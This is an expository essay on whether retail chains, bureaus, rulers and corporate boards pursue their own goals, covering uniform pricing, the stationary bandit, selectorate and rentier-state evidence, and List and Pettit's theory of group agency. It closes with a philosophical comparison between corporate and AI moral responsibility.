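Pricing at American retail chains suggests that many large firms fall far short of maximising profit, even if firms that pollute or cut staff when it pays may seem to be doing so. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, examined scanner data from 2006 to 2014 for 73 chains of food stores, drugstores and general stores. A chain that wanted the most profit would charge more where customers care less about price. Almost all of the chains instead charged nearly the same price for an item at all their stores, whether the area was rich or poor and whether or not they had competitors there.

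In the standard model, the most profitable price is the cost of one more unit multiplied by *η*/(1 + *η*), where *η*, the elasticity, is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 per cent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated *η* for each food store. In a typical chain it ranged from about −2.81, at stores where customers respond more to price, to −2.22, where they respond less. An item that costs the store $1 should therefore sell for $1.55 at the first kind of store and $1.82 at the second, a difference of 17 per cent. The actual difference averaged 0.4 per cent. By this estimate, the median chain gave up $16.1 million a year, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue, a large loss in a business where profits are often only a few per cent of sales.

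The estimate depends on how customers respond to prices over years, but the model mostly measures how they respond within a week. DellaVigna and Gentzkow checked this against 114 stores that changed hands. The stores quickly adopted their new owners' prices, and their customers' longer-run responses were closely related to the weekly ones. A chain may also have good reasons to charge the same everywhere. Customers might resent paying more than people across town, for example, in which case the chain forgoes less profit than estimated. After talking to managers and consultants, DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspected that inertia mattered more, which would make the chains similar to the department store that Cyert and March studied.

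As Winter would have expected, these chains have survived for years with a routine, uniform pricing, that seems to cost them money. But poorer customers do not benefit from the lost profit. They tend to be more sensitive to price, so flexible pricing would make groceries cheaper for them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate that uniform pricing raises prices in the poorest tenth of postal areas by about 10 per cent relative to those in the richest tenth.

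## Rulers who maximise revenue, and why they serve their subjects (1971–2014)

Governments give away most of what they produce, so their officials have no profit to pursue. Economists often assumed that officials served the public instead. From about 1970, several economists assumed that officials and rulers are as selfish as people in business, and worked out how a government of such people would behave. Some concluded that even a selfish ruler has a reason to protect his subjects' work, because he lives off it.

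### Bureaus that want bigger budgets

William Niskanen, a former economist in the US Department of Defense, published *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* in 1971. He defined a bureau as an office that is funded by a grant instead of sales, and whose staff cannot keep the money they save. The head of a bureau therefore can't get richer by cutting costs. But his salary, reputation, power and ability to hand out jobs tend to grow with his budget, so Niskanen supposed that he tries to make the budget as large as possible.

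In Niskanen's model, the legislature that pays for the bureau knows roughly what the service is worth but not what it costs. The bureau knows both and has no competitors, so it can offer a single package and refuse to price anything smaller.

Suppose a legislature values *Q* food inspections at 100*Q* − *Q*² dollars, and each inspection costs $60. It would do best to buy 20, which are worth $1,600 and cost $1,200. The bureau instead proposes 40 for $2,400. Forty inspections are worth $2,400 to the legislature, so it is no worse off than with none and may as well agree. The bureau has doubled its budget, and the legislature has lost the $400 gain it would have made from buying 20. The bureau carries out all 40 inspections at the lowest possible cost, but the last one still costs $60 and is worth only about $20.

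The model holds only if the legislature is very passive. Real legislatures can order an audit, ask another agency for a quote, or cut the budget and see which services suffer. In 1974 Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected that officials might prefer comfort to a bigger agency, and would then do fewer inspections and spend the money saved on extra staff and travel. Niskanen later accepted much of this. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather run a small policy office near the minister than a vast department of clerks. In 1989 Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found little sign that American federal employees in fast-growing agencies earned more.

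There is little evidence that bureaus want ever larger budgets. Niskanen's point about information has held up better, since a bureau that alone knows its costs can pursue its own aims, whatever they are, at its funder's expense.

### A government that taxes all it can

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan treated the whole government as one self-interested agent, which they called Leviathan. They assumed that it collects as much revenue as the constitution allows. They did not think that every government behaves like this, but they advised people writing a constitution to plan for the worst, because those people cannot know who will govern later.

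Even this government does not tax at 100 per cent, since people would stop working or hide what they made. If they produce 100(1 − *t*) when the tax rate is *t*, revenue is 100*t*(1 − *t*). Revenue is 9 at a rate of 90 per cent and reaches its maximum of 25 at a rate of 50 per cent.

Brennan and Buchanan thought that elections restrain such a government only weakly, so they looked for limits on the power to tax. A constitution can restrict what the government may tax. If it may tax only petrol, it has a reason to build good roads, because people drive more on good roads, and so it serves drivers without caring about them. A constitution can also split the power to tax among many local governments, so that residents and businesses can leave a town that charges too much. Brennan and Buchanan therefore predicted that government as a whole would be smaller where taxing and spending were more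 decentralised. Economists call this the Leviathan hypothesis.

Oates (1985), in *Searching for Leviathan*, tested it on 43 countries and on the state and local governments of 48 American states. He measured centralisation mainly by the central government's share of public money or, within a state, the state government's share. He asked whether more centralised places collected more tax relative to income. After allowing for other differences, such as how rich they were, he found no reliable link.

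Oates saw that the prediction could fail even if governments did try to maximise revenue, because citizens might trust local governments with more tasks and because small governments lose economies of scale. He credited the first idea to the economic historian John Wallis.

Later tests have produced conflicting results. Michael Nelson and Jeffrey Zax found some support for the hypothesis within the United States when they counted general-purpose local governments, such as towns, separately from single-purpose ones. Joulfaian and Marlow (1990), in *Government Size and Decentralization*, also found support in American data. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because many use International Monetary Fund figures that record which level of government spends money, even if another level decides how to spend it. A village school can count as local spending even if a national ministry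 sets the taxes, salaries and timetable.

Even a clear result would not reveal what governments want, because competition between them can keep government small either by restraining greedy rulers or by hampering kind ones. Two mayors who care only about their residents might both want to tax factories to pay for schools. If each fears that the factories will move to the other town, both will keep the tax low and underfund the schools. Decentralisation makes government smaller here too, but it hurts the residents.

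### Subjects who paid for wars

Most rulers in history have taxed without a constitution that gave them the power to do so. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compares the making of European states to a protection racket. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it. A king who provokes his neighbours and then taxes his subjects to pay for defence does much the same thing, but legally.

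In Tilly's account, kings fought to hold off or defeat their rivals, and the fighting cost more than their own lands brought in. To raise the money they had to assess property, borrow from merchants and send out collectors, so wars left behind permanent treasuries and tax offices. A national state could emerge this way without anyone planning it. Subjects often resisted, and where resistance was strong, rulers won their cooperation by granting guaranteed rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies.

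Charles I of England had to make this kind of bargain after governing without Parliament for eleven years. In 1640 a war with the Scots forced him to summon Parliament and ask for money, and its members wanted their grievances settled first. But needing money did not always make rulers share power. The rulers of Brandenburg-Prussia built a powerful army while pushing their assemblies aside, and kept the nobles' support partly by leaving them in control of the peasants.

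Tilly attributes some of this variation to how hard it was to collect revenue. A state could tax a busy port with a small staff, but it needed a large bureaucracy to raise the same sum from poor farmland. He also contrasts Europe with many countries that became independent after 1945. Their armies often got weapons and training from a foreign power, so the officers never had to bargain with taxpayers and faced few limits at home.

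This sketch covers several centuries of history and cannot isolate the effect of bargaining. England and the Netherlands had wealthy merchants as well as strong assemblies, and merchants who could move their money abroad might have restrained a king even without a strong assembly. Still, the contrast with foreign-armed states suggests that rulers concede less to their subjects when they can get money and soldiers elsewhere, and other evidence can test this claim.

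### A bandit who stays

The economist Mancur Olson explained the relation between such rulers and their subjects by a few incentives. His *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts from Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed the people in his territory heavily, but he also used his army to put down bandits, including a large band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people apparently preferred Feng's continual theft through taxes to raids by bandits who then moved on.

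Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. People who expect this have little reason to plant or save, so there is soon not much to steal. A stationary bandit, Olson's term for one who settles down and keeps the others out, will still be there for next year's harvest. He does better by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to work. He will forbid murder because it deprives him of taxpayers, and he will pay for order or irrigation if this brings in more than it costs.

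He thinks most governments of large societies began this way, and doubts that any began with an agreement. In a band of fifty people, each family gets a noticeable part of the benefit when it helps keep the peace. In a society of a million, each person bears the full burden of his own effort but gets only about a millionth of the benefit, so nearly everyone waits for somebody else to act.

Olson calls the ruler's stake in his subjects' prosperity an encompassing interest, a more careful version of Hobbes's claim that a monarch's interest is the same as his people's. An Italian villager told the political scientist Edward Banfield that a king owns his country, so he repairs it as a householder repairs faulty wiring. Olson replied that the king is more like someone who owns everything in the country, including people's labour, and charges them as much as they can bear. He compared the king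 to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, a comparison Locke would have recognised.

The ruler must also expect to stay in power. Suppose a mill is worth $1,000 and pays $100 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last twenty years gains more by taxing the mill, while one who expects to last five gains more by seizing it. A ruler who doesn't expect to last therefore goes back to acting like a roving bandit. In Olson's view, this gives subjects good reason to be sincere when they wish the king a long life. It may also explain why they so often accepted the king's son as the next king, even if he was unintelligent. An heir gives the king a reason to care about what happens after his death and makes a war over the succession less likely.

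### How much a selfish ruler spends

A little algebra shows how far this interest goes. Let *G* now stand for public spending, instead of an organisation's other aims as before. Let *Y* be the country's output, which depends on *G*, and let *s* be the share of output that the ruler collects. He pays for *G* out of what he collects and keeps

*sY* − *G*

The ruler should keep spending until the last dollar returns him exactly one dollar. Since he gets only a share *s* of any extra output, this happens when the last dollar raises output by 1/*s* dollars. A ruler who takes a third of output stops when another dollar of spending would add less than three dollars, although his subjects would want him to continue until it added only one dollar.

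For example, suppose that public spending of *G* produces output of 20√*G* and the ruler takes half. He maximises 10√*G* − *G*, so he spends 25. Output is then 100, and he collects 50 and keeps 25 after paying for the spending. If he spent 100, output would be 200 and the country would have the most left over after paying for the spending. But his half would only just cover the cost and he would keep nothing, so he stops at 25. His subjects are still far better off than with no public spending, when they would produce nothing.

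A ruling majority has a larger stake in output, because its members earn a living as well as collecting taxes. If it takes half of output in tax and earns 60 per cent of the rest, it gets 80 per cent of any increase, so it would spend 64.

| Who decides | Stake in output | Public spending | Output | Output minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler who takes half | 50% | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| Majority | 80% | 64 | 160 | 96 |
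| Everybody together | 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The majority would also choose a lower tax rate, which this example leaves out. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a majority with earnings of its own takes less for itself than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of the country's income, it takes nothing for itself and provides the ideal level of public goods. But Olson points out that a lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of national income has no selfish reason to stop taking until each dollar it gains costs the country a hundred.

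Now suppose that only 4√*G* of output depends on public spending, and that the rest of the ruler's revenue comes from oil. He maximises 2√*G* − *G*, so he spends 1. His subjects keep 2, compared with 50 before, while he may be richer than before. Writers on AI have since applied the same reasoning to governments that could get their revenue from machines.

The ruler in the example spends less because his subjects' work now yields less for him to tax. Oil money alone would not cause this neglect. If output were still 20√*G*, a ruler with a fortune in oil would go on spending 25, because that spending would still bring him 50 in tax. He would also spend less if he stopped taxing his subjects heavily, perhaps to keep them quiet. A ruler who takes only a tenth of 20√*G* also maximises 2√*G* − *G* and spends 1, although the country could still make good use of 100.

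A ruler who cares about his subjects spends more. If he gives their income a weight *w*, as before, the ruler who takes half of 20√*G* spends 25(1 + *w*)². With a *w* of 0.2, he spends 36 instead of 25. The same weight makes the ruler who takes a tenth spend nearly 8 instead of 1, a much larger proportional increase. The value of *w* matters much more when a ruler doesn't need his subjects' taxes, because subjects whose taxes he needs do fairly well whatever he feels about them.

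Actual taxes do not fit Olson's theory neatly. As Dourado explains in *An Olsonian puzzle*, the theory predicts that secure autocrats should tax less than those who fear losing power, and that self-interested majorities should tax less still. Yet rich democracies typically collect about a third of national income, more than most dictatorships do. Olson's defenders can reply that he was predicting what rulers take for themselves, whereas democracies spend much of the money on schools and hospitals that voters want. Many dictatorships also lack the staff to collect more. Both answers are reasonable, but they leave tax rates as weak evidence for the theory.

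Long rule has not reliably made autocrats careful either. Mobutu Sese Seko governed Zaire from 1965 to 1997 and let its roads fall apart while he grew rich from copper, loans and foreign aid. Better roads would have given him more trade to tax, but they might also have helped rebels reach him. Most rulers have rivals inside their territory, and Olson's account of the bandit leaves them out.

### Supporters a ruler has to pay

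Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow put rivals at the centre of their theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume a leader wants above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. In a simple two-candidate election, the selectorate is all the voters and the winning coalition is just over half of them. The leader of a military junta may need the support of only a few generals.

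A leader can reward his coalition with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which only supporters receive. Suppose he has $10 million to spend, and clean water would be worth $50 to each person in the country. With 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $10,000, and if he builds waterworks instead, they may leave him for a rival who pays cash. With a million supporters, each would get only $10, so they prefer the water. At 200,000 supporters, each share of the cash is worth $50, and his best choice switches from cash to water, regardless of how much he cares about clean water himself.

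The size of the selectorate also affects how much a leader must pay his coalition. In a one-party state with rigged elections, millions of people may have a nominal vote while the leader needs the support of only a thousand. If one of the thousand helps to overthrow him, the new leader can fill the coalition with other people and leave the plotter out. Fear of this keeps members loyal, so the leader can pay them less and keep the rest of the revenue. The leader of a small junta drawn from a small group of officers has to pay more, because each officer is harder to replace.

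One of the theory's best-known illustrations is Leopold II, who was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. Belgium had an elected parliament and a growing electorate, and during his reign it introduced limits on child labour and broader schooling. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, where he depended on nobody who lived there. His agents forced people to collect rubber, took hostages and killed on an enormous scale. The contrast is hard to explain by his character, since he ruled both places. But he did not make Belgium's laws alone, and European racism would have made the Congolese easier to abuse under many other rulers.

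The statistical evidence is more disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that countries with larger winning coalitions provided more public goods and grew faster. They measured coalition size with a rough index based on how a country chooses its executive and whether the military governs it, so it overlaps heavily with ordinary measures of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that most of the published results disappeared once the tests controlled properly for democracy. Morrow and his colleagues answered with new tests in which coalition size still mattered for many outcomes. It remains hard to tell whether large coalitions help people for the reason the theory gives, or because they usually come with free newspapers, courts and elections.

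### States that live on oil

Oil states are a better test of whether rulers answer to their subjects because they need them. A rentier state gets most of its income from a source that does not depend on its citizens' work, usually oil or gas. Hossein Mahdavy described Iran in these terms in 1970, and the idea spread in the 1980s. If kings gave up power because they needed taxes, rulers with oil should give up less.

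Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products and other commodities did not.

Ross tested several explanations and found some support for each. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and favours, so people press them less for a say in government. They can also afford larger security forces. Oil can make a country rich without moving many people into the kinds of work and education that help them organise.

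However, countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. Saudi Arabia had a powerful royal family before it had an oil industry, and might have remained a monarchy without oil. Poor countries also tend to look more dependent on oil, because a given amount of oil exports is a larger share of a small economy. If poverty makes dictatorship more likely, what looks like an effect of oil may be an effect of poverty.

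Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to solve this by following countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. They first looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose in only eight of them. It rose with resource income in 19, and they saw no clear pattern in the other 26.

Haber and Menaldo also ran regressions on up to 163 countries. These allowed for each country's own fixed tendency towards democracy or dictatorship, so that a long-standing feature such as the Saudi monarchy would not count as an effect of oil. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic, and in some models it seemed to make them slightly more democratic.

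Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They objected that looking only at countries with oil cannot show what oil does, just as a doctor cannot judge a drug by looking only at the patients who took it. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more.

They also argued that most of the 200 years contained no useful test. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person until 1918, and only four did so in 1949. Even then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. In the 1970s governments across the developing world seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Prices also rose sharply, and a ruler could then live off oil as few had been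 able to before.

They compared how often countries became democracies in a given year, counting as oil producers those with more than $100 of oil income per person:

| Period | Countries without oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the rates for the last period, a dictatorship without oil has slightly more than a 50 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within twenty years, while one with oil has about a 27 per cent chance. The gap is wider for countries with more than $500 of oil income per person. After 1980, their yearly rate of transition to democracy was 0.74 per cent, against 3.51 per cent for the others.

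When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil in Haber and Menaldo's model to change around 1980, they found that oil's link with democracy was clearly more negative after that date. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the year chosen for the break. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by one point over five years if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. These figures are averages over all countries, so they understate the effect on dictatorships if, as other research suggests, oil helps dictators to survive but does not harm established democracies such as Norway.

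Andersen and Ross have fairly good evidence that oil has slowed the spread of democracy since about 1980, but their explanation is less secure. Nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976, several years before the effect appears. They think governments needed time to take control of the money, but admit they cannot prove it. Another possibility is that oil could already protect dictators before 1980, when they faced fewer threats. In the table, the rate for oil producers barely changed after 1980, while the rate for all other countries more than doubled as dictatorships fell across Latin America and eastern Europe.

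Some researchers still doubt that oil income has a general effect on democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several statistical methods and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on any of several measures of democracy.

These studies measure whether rulers share power, which is different from whether they serve people. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates have given their citizens free schooling, health care and well-paid government jobs without taxing their wages. A ruler who maximised only revenue would have little reason to do this, since much of the spending yields no tax. Selectorate theory might explain the spending as a way to keep political support, or the ruling families may care about their citizens. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing,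 jobs and benefits. This looks like an attempt to placate people who could make trouble even though they paid little tax.

Migrant workers in the Gulf have had much less of this protection. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates they do most of the work, and for many years they could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Both economies depend on them as a group, but an employer can replace almost any of them with a recruit from abroad, and the governments can deport those who protest.

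## Whether a group can have beliefs and goals of its own (1979–2021)

Economists who model a state as a revenue-maximising ruler equate the state's goals with the ruler's. Michels did much the same with parties and their leaders, and Niskanen with bureaus and their heads. Since the late 1970s, several philosophers have argued that an organisation can also hold a view that most of its members, including those in charge, reject.

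### French's decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a corporation can have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure. This structure has a chart of who reports to whom and who decides what, and rules for recognising corporate decisions. A decision is the corporation's if the right people made it in the right way and it fits company policy. In Fourie's summary, the structure turns individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision by "subordination and synthesis".

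French imagined three executives of the oil company Gulf voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. They have reports from many departments, and so many people have contributed to these that little of any writer's private motive remains. The executives' vote can be truly described both as three people voting and as Gulf deciding to join a cartel. French held that if joining fits Gulf's established policy, Gulf joined for reasons of its own, whatever personal reasons the executives may have had.

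Companies often make decisions in ways their organisation charts don't show. At GM, staff delayed the recall by keeping the faulty switch outside the normal process. If a decision is the company's only when it follows procedure, the delay was not GM's act, and companies could disown their worst conduct because it broke their rules. French's defenders can count settled habits as part of the decision structure. That fits the GM case better, but it makes the structure much harder for an outsider to identify.

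It is also unclear what we gain by saying that Gulf itself decides. If all three executives want the cartel because it will raise Gulf's profits, their wishes fully explain the decision. A stronger argument requires a case where the group's view differs from its members' views, and two legal scholars had described one by 1986.

### Three directors and a recall

Suppose a company makes gas heaters. Its policy is to recall a model if, and only if, the valve is faulty and a faulty valve could injure someone. Its three directors study the evidence and disagree:

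| | Is the valve faulty? | Could a faulty valve injure someone? | Should the company recall the heater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | yes | yes | yes |
| Beth | yes | no | no |
| Carlos | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director reasons well. But if the company adopts the majority's answer to every question, it accepts both grounds for a recall under its own policy and still decides against a recall.

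The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two premises, about the valve and about injuries, and accepting whatever follows. The company then recalls the heater, although two of its three directors think it should not. Or the board can vote only on the recall. The company then keeps selling the heater without a reason that most directors accept, since only Carlos thinks the valve is sound and only Beth thinks a faulty one is harmless.

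Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts with several judges. In one of their examples, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and three judges split just as the directors do. Philip Pettit saw that the same problem can arise in any group that gives reasons for its decisions, and called it the discursive dilemma. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin 2018) traces a branch of theory to these two versions of the problem.

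The US Supreme Court faced a real case of this kind in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Oreste Fulminante had confessed to a murder, and the nine justices disagreed about whether the confession was coerced and whether using it at his trial had harmed him. Five thought it was coerced and five thought it had harmed him, but only four believed both. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the confession was voluntary, which on his own view meant that the conviction should stand. But he accepted the majority's finding that it was coerced, and voted that using it had harmed Fulminante. Fulminante got a new trial, although five of the nine justices would have upheld his conviction if each had followed only their own views.

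A group can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit describe three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee denies a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each claim, so if they vote claim by claim, they will buy the guard.

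Groups can also get into this position gradually. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose a third of the members want both policies and accept the spending cuts, a third want only lower taxes, and a third want only more defence spending. If the party won't borrow, it must either break a promise that most members supported or make spending cuts that most of them oppose.

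How often the dilemma arises depends on how members disagree. If each of the three directors tossed a coin to answer each question, one about the valve and one about injuries, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers would produce it, or about 9 per cent. As the board grows, the figure approaches 25 per cent. Real directors read the same reports and talk to one another, so these figures don't show how often real boards face the dilemma.

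### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting to a much wider class of rules. Let *P* be the claim that the valve is faulty and *Q* the claim that a faulty valve could injure someone. The group has to judge *P*, *Q*, and the combined claim "*P* and *Q*", which under the company's policy settles whether to recall. Every member judges all three claims, and each member's judgements are logically consistent.

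List and Pettit look for a rule that turns the members' answers into the group's answers and meets three conditions. Universal domain means the rule works for every combination of logically coherent views the members might hold. Anonymity means the result doesn't depend on who holds which views, so two directors could swap all their opinions without changing it. Systematicity means the group's judgement on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and in the same way for every claim. If the same people accept two claims, the group accepts both or neither.

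They prove that no rule meeting these conditions will always give the group answers that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete answers settle every question, consistent ones never accept both a claim and its denial, and deductively closed ones include whatever follows from the claims the group accepts. Simple majority voting, two-thirds voting and unanimity all fail, as would a rule that let the minority win.

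The proof for three directors uses a case in which two accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two deny "*P* and *Q*". Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the company must accept all three of these judgments or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", which implies *P*, although it has not accepted *P*.

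The same argument applies to any larger board with an odd number of directors. The extra directors can come in pairs, one who accepts both *P* and *Q* and one who rejects both, so that each pair adds one supporter to *P*, one to *Q* and one to the denial of "*P* and *Q*". If the number of directors is even, they can split equally over "*P* and *Q*", and the rule must then accept both the claim and its denial, or neither.

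List and Pettit admit that systematicity is a demanding condition, since a group may have good reason to treat some questions differently from others. But Mongin points out that theirs was only the first of many such theorems. Later ones often let the rule differ from claim to claim, as long as the group's judgement on each claim depends only on what members think of that claim. The impossibility still holds if the questions are sufficiently connected.

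Hobbes worried that a divided assembly might be mute, but he did not consider that one which always reached a majority might contradict itself.

### What a group gives up to stay consistent

A group can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions. Hobbes's monarchy gives up anonymity, because one person's views settle everything. Many companies do something similar by letting directors resolve conflicts among other members' views, though shareholders can revolt.

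The heater company gives up systematicity when it votes on premises and deduces the rest. This works only if the board agrees which questions are premises. Beth might reasonably be surer that a recall is unnecessary than of any claim about the valve. She could then argue that the board should vote on the recall first and revise its view of the valve to fit.

A group can also leave some questions open. When judging three claims, it can accept only those that more than two-thirds of its members support. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted claim, so even if different people reject each one, at least one member accepts them all. That member's views are consistent, so the group's must be too. On a board of nine, a claim needs seven votes, and the company may have no view on whether its valve is faulty.

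Members' views do not always form the awkward pattern. If an odd number of directors can stand in a single line so that, for every claim, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it, majority voting gives the company the views of the director in the middle. Discussion may bring a board closer to this arrangement, though it can also drive people apart.

List and Pettit infer that a group must sometimes depart from its members' majority views if it is to answer the questions it has to act on and stay consistent whatever its members think. The inference is sound but depends on those requirements. A board can follow the majority on everything if its members' views align in a way that keeps the majority positions consistent, or if it never checks its record closely enough to notice a contradiction.

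In *Group agency and supervenience* (2008), List and Pettit explain what this implies about how a group relates to its members. Suppose Beth now opposed the recall because she, like Carlos, thought the valve was sound. The directors would still oppose a recall by two to one, but the company, voting on premises, would now find that the valve was not faulty and would not recall the heater. The company's decision therefore depends on the whole set of its directors' views, not just their views about a recall. List and Pettit insist that group agency is still "nothing mysterious", since once a group has a procedure, its members' attitudes determine its own.

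### Explaining everything by individuals

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit went further and argued that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. Kurt Sylvan replied in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) that this doesn't follow. Even if a group often believes what few of its members believe, and the members' views on one question affect the group's view on another, the group can still be predictable from facts about its members. For example, anyone who knows the directors' votes and the voting rule can work out what the heater company will do.

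Sylvan is right about people who have the ballots, but regulators and customers rarely have them. They may know only that the company has officially accepted that its valve is faulty. From this they can predict that the company will choose a different valve for the next model and warn its repair staff, even if half the board has changed by then. Explaining the company's actions by its beliefs can therefore be useful even if a complete explanation in terms of individuals exists.

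Some individualists object mainly for moral reasons. Shortly after the Second World War, H. D. Lewis argued that respect for individual dignity requires us to recognise that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do. Manuel Velasquez objected that every corporate action originates in some member, but Fourie notes that he still allowed the corporation to shape its members' intentions as well as carry them out.

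That concession matters because explanations in terms of individuals nearly always mention roles. Carlos's opinion of the valve affects the company because he is a director, and there are no directors without a company. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, points out that members of groups such as orchestras and parliaments can do things and hold attitudes that they could not outside those groups. A thousand people do not pass a law just by agreeing that theft is wrong. An individualist can answer that roles consist of what people expect of one another and will enforce. This is probably true, but it doesn't conflict with List and Pettit's view, which never required a company to exist independently of the people in it.

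In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit rejects the ideas that group agency is only a metaphor, that it really belongs to particular individuals, and that theories of society can do without it. The employees with the safety guard are a good counterexample to the second idea, because the group acts on the belief that the danger is serious, the guard works and the cost is bearable, but no employee believes all three.

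Individualists have a better objection: members can vote dishonestly. If Beth knows that the board votes only on premises, she can stop the recall by voting that the valve is sound, even though she doesn't believe it. The company's official view is then that the valve is sound, although most of its directors disagree. Someone who treats the company as an agent weighing evidence will conclude that the evidence for a fault was weak. To understand what happened, they would need to know what Beth wanted and how she went about getting it. Explanations in terms of the group therefore work best when members report their views honestly, and a procedure that gives them reasons to lie makes the group's beliefs a poor guide to the facts.

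The dilemma might instead show that groups are bad agents, rather than that they have minds of their own. The firms Cyert and March describe deal with one problem at a time and can keep conflicting targets for years. A company has to resolve some of its contradictions, because it cannot both recall a heater and not recall it, but it can leave many others unresolved, especially when they are in different departments' files.

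### From judgements to goals

List and Pettit's theorem concerns judgements, which people either make or don't, rather than preferences. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments: Two Impossibility Results Compared* (List and Pettit 2004) compares it with impossibility results for preferences, the best known of which is Kenneth Arrow's, from 1951. An older puzzle illustrates Arrow's result. Suppose a company has three directors, and Ahmed ranks three projects A, B, C, Beth ranks them B, C, A, and Carlos ranks them C, A, B. Most directors prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so no project has majority support over both of the others. If the board votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, it chooses C. If it starts with B against C and then votes on the winner against A, it chooses A. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore affect which project the company appears to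 want.

So a group's goals, like its beliefs, can differ from anything a majority of its members would endorse. But neither result is a reason to expect the group to care less about people than its members do. In both examples of voting on premises, the group did more for safety than most of its members wanted. It recalled a heater in one and bought a guard against electrocution in the other.

The opposite case is just as easy to build. Suppose the company launches a new heater if it is safe and will sell. Ahmed thinks it is safe and will sell, Beth thinks it will sell but is dangerous, and Carlos thinks it is safe but won't sell. If the directors vote on each premise separately, the company launches a heater that two of the three wanted to keep off the market. In the notation *U* = *G* + *wW*, the directors and the company may all give customers' welfare the same weight *w* and disagree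 only about the facts.

A company can still be indifferent to its customers when everyone in it cares about them. Its policy might tell directors to ask only whether a product will sell and whether it is legal. The directors could answer both questions honestly and agree on every answer, while all privately worrying that someone will get hurt. *w* is zero because the directors are never asked about danger, and no voting rule would change that. Anyone worried about what companies do to people has at least as much reason to examine the choice of questions as the way votes are counted.

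### List's comparison with AI

List extended the theory to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argued that organised groups and some AI systems can both meet his conditions for agency and affect the rest of society by pursuing their goals. People make both, neither is human, and both can cause harm for which it is hard to find a person to blame.

For example, suppose the company launches the heater and it injures someone. Beth said it was dangerous, Carlos voted against launching it for other reasons, and Ahmed made an honest mistake. None of them deserves much blame, though they might deserve some for adopting such a risky way of deciding. List thinks the company itself can be responsible. On his account, a responsible agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge its options as right or wrong, and have enough control to act on that judgement.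 A company can meet these conditions if its procedures let it consider whether a launch would be wrong and cancel it if so. This capacity is close to the ability to reflect on reasons, which Pauer-Studer found missing from the basic definition of an agent.

List thinks an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions, but somebody would have to build it to be able to make moral judgements and act on them, not just to pursue goals well. A company starts with an advantage because it can draw on the moral sense of the people in it, if its procedures let them use it.

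Many philosophers disagree. In 2026, Fourie still classed the moral agency of corporations as contested and that of individual AI systems as controversial. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that robots could not be responsible, even if they had all the abilities that responsibility requires, because others engineered their values. Their argument seems stronger against machines than against companies, because a company's members can often rewrite the aims its founders set.

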